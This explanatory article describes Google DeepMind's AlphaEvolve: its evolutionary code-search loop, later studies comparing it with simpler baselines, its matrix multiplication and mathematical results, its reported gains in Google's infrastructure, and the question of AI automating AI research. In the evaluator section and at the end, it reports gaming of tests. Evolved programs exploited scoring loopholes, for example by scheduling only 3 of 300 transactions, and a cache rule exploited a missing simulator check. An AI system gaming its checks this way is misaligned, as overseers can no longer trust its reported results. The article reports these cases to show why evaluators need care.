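# DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the debate over AI automating AI research

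## What is AlphaEvolve, and how does it find better programs?

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that improves computer programs. A user supplies a program that works, even if it performs poorly, and a second program that scores it. Large language models from Google's Gemini family, which are AI systems trained to write and edit text and code, then propose changes, and AlphaEvolve builds further changes on the versions that score well. Google DeepMind announced the system on 14 May 2025 in a blog post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) gave the technical account in *AlphaEvolve*, an 18-author white paper dated 16 May. The results include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, savings in Google's data centres and slightly faster training of Gemini.

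AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training brought it into the debate over automating AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better ones. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system helps make a better one, which then helps more. How close AlphaEvolve comes to either depends on how much of the work its users still do.

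AlphaEvolve builds on evolutionary search, a decades-old method that makes many variants of a solution, scores them, and builds new variants from the best. When researchers applied this method to programs, they had to write the rules for altering code by hand, and good rules are hard to design. AlphaEvolve instead uses a language model to alter the code, which can make the sort of change a programmer might make.

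### The loop

The user puts a pair of special comments around each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change. Code outside those blocks stays the same and connects the changeable parts. The starting version has to run, but it can be as simple as single-line functions that return constants. The user also writes the evaluator, a program that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores, with higher scores being better. If the goal is to find the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property, for example, the evaluator runs the candidate code to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. In other applications, it has to train and test a machine-learning model before it can return a score.

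From there the system repeats one cycle, which Novikov and colleagues write in six lines of pseudocode:

1. AlphaEvolve draws from its database a parent, the program it will try to improve, and some "inspirations", other earlier programs that serve as examples.
2. It builds a prompt out of these programs, their scores, instructions, and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
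3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each edit quotes an exact passage of the parent and gives the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

Many of these cycles run at once. The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate most of the suggestions and a slower one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to generate occasional better ones.

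Scoring a program can take far more computing than writing it. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, so it makes sense to weed out bad ones early. The user can order the tests from easiest to hardest, and a program that does poorly on an easy test never reaches the harder ones.

If AlphaEvolve always used its current best program as the parent, it could get stuck on a design that no small change improves. It borrows from two older methods that guard against this. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate in each niche, as *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. If program length defines the niches, the best short program survives even when longer programs perform better. The "island" method runs several populations side by side and lets them exchange programs occasionally, so that one early success does not take over all of them.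 Novikov and colleagues say only that their database is inspired by a combination of the two methods, and they do not publish its exact rules.

AlphaEvolve can evolve programs that search for an answer, as well as programs that are themselves the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, mostly using search programs. Each program receives the best mathematical object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a better one. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model thus leads to a low-compute search through millions of possibilities. The final object often comes from a series of different programs, in which the early ones search broadly and the later ones make small refinements.

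### One cycle, worked through

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program, which uses a plain network with three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). Its accuracy is 0.796, and its score on a second measure, which also reflects the classifier's confidence in its answers, is 0.230, for an average of 0.513. The prompt then gives the program to improve, which uses three residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them). This program scores 0.862 and 0.387 on the same measures, for an average of 0.624. The prompt also includes an instruction to propose a new idea in the form of edits.

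The model's reply starts with a diagnosis that the network is too simple and needs more capacity and some protection against overfitting, the tendency to memorise the training images. The first of its two edits increases the number of residual blocks from three to six. The second replaces the training method, Adam, with a variant called AdamW and adds weight decay, which keeps the network's internal numbers small.

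AlphaEvolve swaps in the new passages and sends the child to the evaluator, which trains the larger network and measures it. The white paper gives no score for this child. An average above 0.624 would make it a strong candidate for parent in later rounds, and a lower one would count against it, though the database might still keep it for variety. The diagnosis may be wrong, but that hardly matters because only the measured scores affect what happens next. This limits the harm from language models' tendency to produce plausible errors.

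### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had built a similar loop before. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which paired a language model with an evaluator and beat the best known results on several problems. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines to improve one score, and it needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. It drew millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones.

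AlphaEvolve works on whole files, up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and can optimize for several scores at once. It needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. Needing fewer samples lets it take on new kinds of problem, such as those where evaluating each candidate takes many hours, which would be impractical with millions of candidates.

### Which part does the work?

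Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing the parts one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They did this on two problems, finding matrix multiplication algorithms and the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

The researchers tested two reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on both problems. One had no evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, and the other left the background material out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication they tested three more. One used only a small language model, one could change only a single function instead of the whole file, and one could not write and refine its own instructions. They report that every part made a significant difference.

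The version without evolution is a weak baseline, though. Anyone working without AlphaEvolve would at least ask the model for many fresh solutions and keep the best, or continue from the best program so far. The ablation is good evidence that building on earlier results helps, but it doesn't show whether a simpler system would have done as well.

Researchers took up that question in 2026, mostly using open reimplementations such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve because AlphaEvolve's code is not public. Their findings therefore apply to AlphaEvolve only by analogy.

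*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of the white paper's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling, which asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sequential sampling, which shows the model a few of its earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without error, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Sequential sampling also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on four of the nine problems, but it fell far short on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, with 438 spheres against AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve reached only 402. The experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so no single comparison means much, but the overall pattern is hard to reconcile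 with the idea that elaborate selection is essential.

Differences in prompt length complicate such comparisons. A step of evolution needs a long prompt full of earlier programs, while a fresh attempt needs only the task description. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that one step of evolution used nearly six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as one fresh attempt. It then compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using the same number of tokens for each method. Of the 15 comparisons, evolution did slightly worse in one, better by 5% or less in 11, and better by 23% to 28% in three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem, in which points must be placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, and where improving a good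 program keeps producing better results.

These margins probably understate evolution's advantage in long runs, because on most tasks independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still improving. AlphaEvolve's budgets are unknown but likely much larger than those in the simple-baseline experiments, so evolution may have contributed more there than the margins suggest. As contrary evidence, Gideoni and colleagues cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which, at budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment, a very simple evolutionary program was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements.

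Comparisons at equal budget are also rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search given the same budget.

Maintaining a varied set of programs seems less necessary than the evolutionary loop itself. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 scaffolds, the programs that decide what a language model sees and what happens to its output. The study tested four open models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million samples. The baseline scaffold always edits the best program so far, and no other scaffold was reliably better across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The strongest differed from the baseline only in picking a random earlier program as parent one time in five, and its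 lead was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of scaffolds tried. The full OpenEvolve method, with islands, MAP-Elites and inspirations, ranked last. Because the baseline also evolves programs by building on its own best result, the study is evidence against the additions but not against the central idea. The models were also weaker than those available to Google.

Comparing methods by single runs can be badly misleading. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three methods forty times each on a data-transfer task. The method with the worst expected result from a single run had the best result when each method's best of forty runs was compared.

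In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits made in 121 runs of four open systems. Typically, about 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise its score. The researchers also took 15 programs from partway through mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical constants with a conventional optimiser, allowing 24 evaluations each. In 13 cases, the result matched or beat the best program of the entire run. On such problems, ordinary tuning seems to do the work of the later stages of evolution with less computation.

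The choice of language model matters more for some problems than for others. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a weaker model sometimes helped, perhaps because it added variety.

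*FormuEvo* (2026) describes an evolutionary system that rewrites optimisation problems so that standard solvers can handle them efficiently. The researchers credit the evolutionary framework for the system's success because it outperformed the best rival methods with each of three language models. The similar results suggest that the choice among those models mattered little, but they don't show whether the gains came from evolution or from sampling a model repeatedly. Better evidence for the framework is that performance dropped when the researchers removed either the system's memory or its analysis of the solver's behaviour.

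Stronger models may also make a fixed search rule unnecessary. Farahbakhsh and colleagues let a coding agent, a language model that can run code and use tools, decide which earlier programs to revisit and when to try a different approach. On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, the agent matched or beat every earlier method that used the same model. It still used two parts of AlphaEvolve's design, a database of past attempts and an evaluator.

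### What people supply

If many search recipes perform about equally well, more of the credit belongs to how people set up the problem. The clearest example comes from Gideoni and colleagues, who tested a problem known as the uncertainty inequality. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched it. The researchers then reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions and be easier to optimise. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the one from search alone.

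Hints in the prompt have a similar effect. When asked to pack circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best result in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, but in only one of three with a bare description. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same effect in AlphaEvolve. In one geometry problem, where smaller sets are better, it at first found only mediocre constructions. Once the prompt included the size that was possible, its results improved immediately and eventually reached that size. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

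The evaluator needs just as much care. A score that rises smoothly as a candidate gets closer to the goal often guides the search better than a count of successes. If the score doesn't fully match the real aim, the system can find loopholes in the test instead of real solutions, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon." In the token-cost experiments by Oved and colleagues, one program scored five times the baseline at scheduling database transactions because it scheduled only 3 of the 300, and the evaluator didn't check that all of them were included. Selection makes such flaws worse because programs that cheat successfully become parents of later candidates.

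People therefore choose the problem, decide what counts as a better answer and write code to measure it, and AlphaEvolve searches for programs that score well. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as the system's main limitation. Problems in mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems can often be scored automatically. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as a program's simplicity, but the developers had not optimised AlphaEvolve to rely on such grades. In the natural sciences, only some experiments can be simulated or automated, and AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments.

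## What did it discover in matrix multiplication and mathematics?

AlphaEvolve's most famous discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also improved on the best known answers to about a fifth of the mathematical problems its developers first tried. The results are correct, but the matrix result was less new than the announcement suggested, and many of the mathematical gains were small.

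### Why one multiplication fewer matters

Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. A 4 × 4 product has 16 entries, and the school method uses four multiplications for each, or 64 in all. The same method uses eight for a 2 × 2 product, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough.

Strassen's method multiplies sums of entries instead of single entries. Let a₂₁ be the entry in row 2, column 1 of the first matrix, and b₂₁ its counterpart in the second. The bottom-left entry of the answer is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁. Strassen gets it by adding two products, (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ and a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁), in which the a₂₂b₁₁ terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but each product is also used in another entry of the answer, and sharing products this way reduces the total to seven multiplications.

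A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method therefore multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. The same approach, called recursion, works on larger matrices. Adding two large blocks takes far less work than multiplying them, so the number of multiplications determines how fast the work grows. With Strassen's method, doubling the number of rows, n, multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^2.807 instead of n^3. A 4 × 4 method with 48 multiplications lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.792.

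Theorists already have methods with lower exponents. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) puts the lowest at 2.371339, but many such methods are faster only for astronomically large matrices. Small, explicit methods like Strassen's are more likely to be useful in practice, but 2.792 is not the lowest exponent among them either. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) cites a scheme for 84 × 84 matrices with an exponent of 2.781.

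### How AlphaEvolve found the algorithm

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication algorithm by evolving a search program.

Every method of Strassen's type computes a set of products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. It then takes weighted sums of these products to get the entries of the answer. A method with 48 products for 4 × 4 matrices has 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations for the method to work on every pair of matrices.

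Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error, as in training a neural network. The evaluator ran each evolved version on several matrix sizes, from many random starting points. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the weights to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate solution could not pass.

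Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, a growing penalty for weights that were not whole numbers or half-integers, and a step that replaced some weights at random. In the published example, the starting program already used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The researchers seem to have made that choice, which mattered a great deal later.

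The same approach improved the record for 14 matrix sizes, each by one to three multiplications. The record for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, for example, fell from 66 multiplications to 63. AlphaEvolve only equalled the records for 3 × 3 matrices (23) and 5 × 5 matrices (93). For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4 × 4 result came from a simple starting program.

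### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

The white paper calls the 4 × 4 result "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". "In this setting" limits the claim to recursive methods for ordinary real or complex numbers. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues also acknowledge other methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications but do not work recursively. These typically depend on the rule that ab = ba, which holds for numbers but not for matrix blocks.

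Even with those limits, Igor Kaporin had found a 48-multiplication method for complex 4 × 4 matrices before AlphaEvolve did, using numerical optimisation. His paper, *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, appeared in a mathematics journal in November 2024, six months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Dumas and colleagues mention it in a footnote as an earlier announcement of a similar result.

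The two methods differ, however. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's method has no equivalent that avoids complex numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve's method has one. AlphaEvolve was second to reach 48 multiplications for complex matrices, but its method led to the first known 48-multiplication method for real matrices.

### Does it work for real numbers?

When Google DeepMind announced the result, nobody had published that real-number version. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, saw this as a serious weakness. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), Davis pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. If a method needs complex numbers even when both matrices are real, it takes between 50 real multiplications, if only one of its 48 multiplications is complex, and 144, if all of them are. Both figures are higher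 than Strassen's 49, and most matrices used in practice are real.

The objection was correct for the algorithm as published, but within a few weeks, in June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic posted a version that uses only rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). They relied on a symmetry of matrix multiplication. If V is a matrix with an inverse, then multiplying AV by V⁻¹B gives the same answer as multiplying A by B, because V and its inverse cancel. Changes of this kind turn one method into a family of methods with the same number of multiplications. They found a method in AlphaEvolve's family that works without complex numbers.

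Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran and colleagues later proved that no member of the family uses only whole numbers.

### When does 48 beat 49?

Saving a multiplication only helps if it does not cost too many extra additions. The first rational version needed 315 other operations, meaning additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4×4×4⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut this to 204. If F(n) is the total number of operations for matrices with n rows, their method gives

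F(n) = 48 F(n/4) + 204 (n/4)²,

which works out at 7.375 n^2.7925 − 6.375 n². The main rival is Shmuel Winograd's refinement of Strassen's method, whose leading term is 6 n^2.8074. The new method has the smaller exponent but the larger constant, so it wins only when n^0.0149 exceeds 7.375/6. That happens at about 1.06 million rows, where each matrix has more than a trillion entries.

The answer depends heavily on which versions are compared. "Alternative basis" versions convert the matrices to a more convenient form at the start and convert the result back at the end, which reduces the number of additions in between.

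| 48-multiplication version | Rival with Strassen's exponent | Rows at which 48 wins, by leading terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, constant 7.375 | Strassen–Winograd, constant 6 | about 1.06 million |
| Ordinary, constant 7.375 | Best ordinary 49-multiplication version, constant 5.727 | about 24 million |
| Alternative basis, constant 5.667 | Alternative basis, constant 5 | about 4,500 |

The last figure is too low because the conversions still add noticeable computation at that size. Including the smaller terms moves the crossing to between 16,384 and 65,536 rows.

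All these estimates also assume that a program keeps splitting the matrices until it reaches single numbers, which is a poor way to use either method. For one pair of 4 × 4 matrices of numbers, the new method takes 252 operations, while the school method takes 112. A sensible program would stop splitting earlier and multiply the remaining blocks by the school method. Compared with the best ordinary 49-multiplication version, each use of the new method then saves one block multiplication but adds 48 other block operations. For blocks with m rows, this saves about 2m³ operations and adds 48m². The new method therefore takes fewer operations once m passes about 25, when the full matrices have only about 100 rows.

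The new method can reduce the operation count for matrices of ordinary size, but each use saves at most one block multiplication in 49, or about 2%. It may not run any faster on a real computer, because adding large blocks moves a lot of data in and out of memory and modern chips have circuits designed for the standard method. Dumas and colleagues report no measured speed-up and leave speed tests to future work. The faster routine that AlphaEvolve wrote for training Gemini did not use this algorithm.

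Rounding errors, a common worry with fast methods, look manageable. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) presents a variant that was almost always more accurate than earlier fast methods on random matrices, although it needs 284 other operations instead of 204.

### The other mathematical results

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The aim was usually to construct an object that beat every known example on some measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions may already be the best possible.

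The developers' best-known example is the kissing number in 11 dimensions. *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that the doctoral student Mikhail Ganzhinov showed that at least 592 spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593. Its other gains varied in size. It shortened the edge of the enclosing hexagon in one packing problem from 4.000 to 3.942, but lowered a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős only from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

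Davis doubted that such results added much to mathematics, but stressed that this was not an expert's judgement. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve's one extra sphere closed only 0.36% of the gap between Ganzhinov's earlier record of 592 for the kissing number and the proved upper limit of 868. Ganzhinov's record came from a general study of symmetry that also produced new records in 10 and 14 dimensions, and Davis thought that study more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. Davis also complained that Google DeepMind had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, which made its success rate hard to judge.

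The larger study by Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, partly answered both points. It describes all 67 of its problems, including those on which AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea, and they say experts could probably have matched some of its improvements by conventional methods.

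Some of the study's results covered many cases instead of setting a single record. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. Georgiev and colleagues studied these sets in spaces whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. They scored each program on many primes at once, which rewarded constructions that followed a general rule. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule that works for every prime p that is one more than a multiple of 4 and gives a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. The previous bound had the same first two terms, so the gain was slight. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then proved the formula, and AlphaProof, another Google system, put the proof in a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked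 it by hand.

On a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it and then found a better construction themselves, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao. This is better evidence of mathematical value than one extra sphere, although people supplied the decisive step.

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to obtain general theorems from finite objects. One theorem concerns dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Researchers already knew that guaranteeing a solution within a factor of 0.9883 of the best is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Such proofs depend on a "gadget", a small network used to translate a known hard problem into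 the new one. AlphaEvolve found a better gadget with 19 nodes, which lowered the figure to 0.987, so even a slightly weaker guarantee is now known to be hard.

Nagda and colleagues also looked for Ramanujan graphs, highly regular networks that resemble random ones, with unusually large cuts. Earlier computer searches had found suitable examples with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found them with up to 163. AlphaEvolve also made checking gadgets 10,000 times faster, so it could search much larger ones. The researchers still verified the final gadgets with the original slow program, so a mistake in the faster code could not affect the theorem.

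Several of AlphaEvolve's records were soon beaten. Georgiev and colleagues note that other researchers had already improved some of the white paper's results, and Gideoni and colleagues later improved AlphaEvolve's result on the uncertainty inequality. The record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions has risen from 593 to 604 through EinsteinArena, a Together AI platform where AI agents share partial results and build on each other's work. By late 2026, AI systems were settling famous open problems with complete proofs and counterexamples, which goes far beyond improving a numerical record. Some of those results came from general models given little more than a statement of the problem.

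## How much did it improve Google's data centres, chips and the training of Gemini?

AlphaEvolve recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, although other tools found the same change. It sped up a routine for running a large AI model, but Google has not reported using the faster version. All of these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them.

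### Scheduling jobs in the data centres

Software called Borg assigns each job in Google's data centres to a machine. Each job needs both processor capacity (CPUs) and memory, so if a machine runs out of memory while half its CPUs are idle, no other job can use them. Engineers call that idle capacity "stranded", and the amount depends on which jobs go to which machines.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using. The rule gives each available machine a score, and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Let c be the share of a machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found is

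score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A job might need 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 CPUs and 8 GB free, it would use a share c = 0.25 of the free CPUs and m = 0.5 of the free memory, so the score is −(0.25 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5) = −3.25. On a machine with 4 CPUs and 8 GB free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3.0. The job goes to the second machine, which scores higher because its free CPUs and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. That machine then has 2 CPUs and 4 GB free, still in the same proportion, whereas the first would have had 6 CPUs left but only 4 GB.

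The two ratios, m/c and c/m, add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalise a poor match. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so a machine with 16 CPUs and 32 GB free would score −2.25, higher than both of the others.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google rolled it out to every data centre. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's predictions. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, so an early version of the system must have found it by spring 2024.

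This is the best supported of the four results, because the gain showed up in real use and the comparison was with a rule Google relied on. Recovering 0.7% of capacity is like getting seven extra machines for every thousand. Google has not said how much capacity was stranded before, so it is unclear whether the new rule fixed most of the problem or a small part of it.

The risk was also low. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Google had also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the scoring, but preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because the rule performed better and because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code.

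### A faster kernel for training Gemini

Google trains Gemini on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Much of the work is multiplying matrices too large for a chip to handle at once, so a kernel (a small, heavily used routine written for a particular chip) cuts them into tiles. Tiles of the wrong size leave the chip waiting for data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory, the operations before and after the multiplication, and the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions.

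Engineers could choose tile sizes by running an automatic search or by writing a general rule by hand. The search interrupted researchers' work and had to be rerun whenever the matrix shapes changed, while writing the rule took deep knowledge of both the kernel and the chip. AlphaEvolve's task was to write a better rule.

Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that people at Google were using. They used half of them in the evaluator, which timed each candidate rule on real TPUs, and the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. Each candidate changed only the tile sizes and not the mathematics, so it could slow the kernel down but could not make its results wrong.

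The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and Google put it into production. Novikov told VentureBeat that this produced an end-to-end saving of 1% on Gemini's training. According to the white paper, the work took days of automated experiments instead of "several months of dedicated engineering effort". Novikov and colleagues wrote "weeks" rather than months in their announcement two days earlier, so the saving in engineers' time is at best a rough estimate.

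### How much is 1%?

Google has not published the kernel's share of training time, but the two percentages allow a rough estimate. A kernel that runs 23% faster finishes in 1/1.23 of the time, or about 81%, which saves 19%. If that saving equals 1% of the whole training run, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the run.

The kernel now takes a little over 4% of training time, so speeding it up further could save at most about another 4%. Larger savings have to come from other parts of the training code. This estimate assumes that every second saved in the kernel shortens training by a second. Chips often do several things at once, and if other work ran at the same time as part of the kernel, the kernel's true share was larger.

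Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the 1% saving equals about two days of general progress (ln(1/0.99)/ln 6 of a year), and it would take nearly 180 such savings to match a full year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which family of models they used to calibrate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older estimate of two- to sixfold, and at twofold the 1% would be worth about five days. Ho and colleagues also count the calculations needed to train a model, whereas AlphaEvolve's rule gets through the same calculations faster. The two can therefore be compared only in terms of cost.

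The saving is worth having because it applies to every training run that uses the kernel, but on its own it barely changes how fast Gemini improves. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate". Whether they amount to an early form of recursive self-improvement is a separate question.

### A chip circuit and an attention kernel

The other two results are weaker evidence of practical benefit.

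Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the code for an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, written in Verilog, a language that hardware engineers use. They wanted the circuit to be smaller and use less power without changing what it computes. Engineers had already optimised it heavily, but AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits and removed them. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

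However, the synthesis tools that later turn such a description into a physical circuit independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would presumably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Google has given no figure for the area or power saved. The result does show that the system can make a correct edit to a real chip design, at an earlier stage than the usual tools.

The last task concerned FlashAttention, a widely used fast version of attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each piece of a text to the others. Novikov and colleagues took the low-level code that Google's compiler had produced for one important model and asked AlphaEvolve to edit it directly. People rarely edit such code, because the compiler has already optimised it and its format is meant for debugging. The evaluator compared each edited version with the original on random inputs,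 and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Both figures are for one configuration of one model running on GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that compete with TPUs. They apply to using a finished model, so they are separate from the 1% saving in training. The white paper describes adding such improvements to the compiler as a possibility and does not give the effect on the model's total running time.

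### What Google has reported since

On 7 May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a report on AlphaEvolve's first year in public. They describe it as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, mentions a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the new chips. The report does not say what the circuit does, how much it saves, or whether it is the one from 2025.

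Google has also published no figure for Gemini's training time beyond the original 1% saving. When it offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated that figure along with the original 0.7% and 23%. Google may have found further savings and kept them private.

The May report adds three results for other systems. The simplest is a 20% cut in "write amplification" in Spanner, one of Google's large databases. Spanner regularly merges and rewrites its files, so it writes more data to storage than users asked it to. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for when to merge. Google has not described the test. The other two results seem to come from research papers, which describe them more modestly than the report does.

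AlphaEvolve is said to have found a set of rules for processor caches in two days, where people would have needed months. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a replacement rule decides what to throw out when the cache is full. The claim appears to come from *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which describes using AlphaEvolve to write such rules. In two days, it produced one that beat the best earlier rule by 5.3 percentage points on recordings of Google workloads, measured in instructions completed per clock cycle. The researchers tested the rule in a simulator and do not report building it into a chip.

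The two-day figure also comes from workloads that earlier designers had hardly studied. The rule that AlphaEvolve started from did worse on them than the simplest standard method. On SPEC 2006, a benchmark that researchers have worked on for years, the search took 18 days and gained 0.9%. Gupta, Jain and colleagues estimate that it was three to five times as fast as human designers. People still had to check that the rules could be built in hardware. An early candidate that seemed to win by 3% to 4% turned out to be exploiting a missing check in the simulator.

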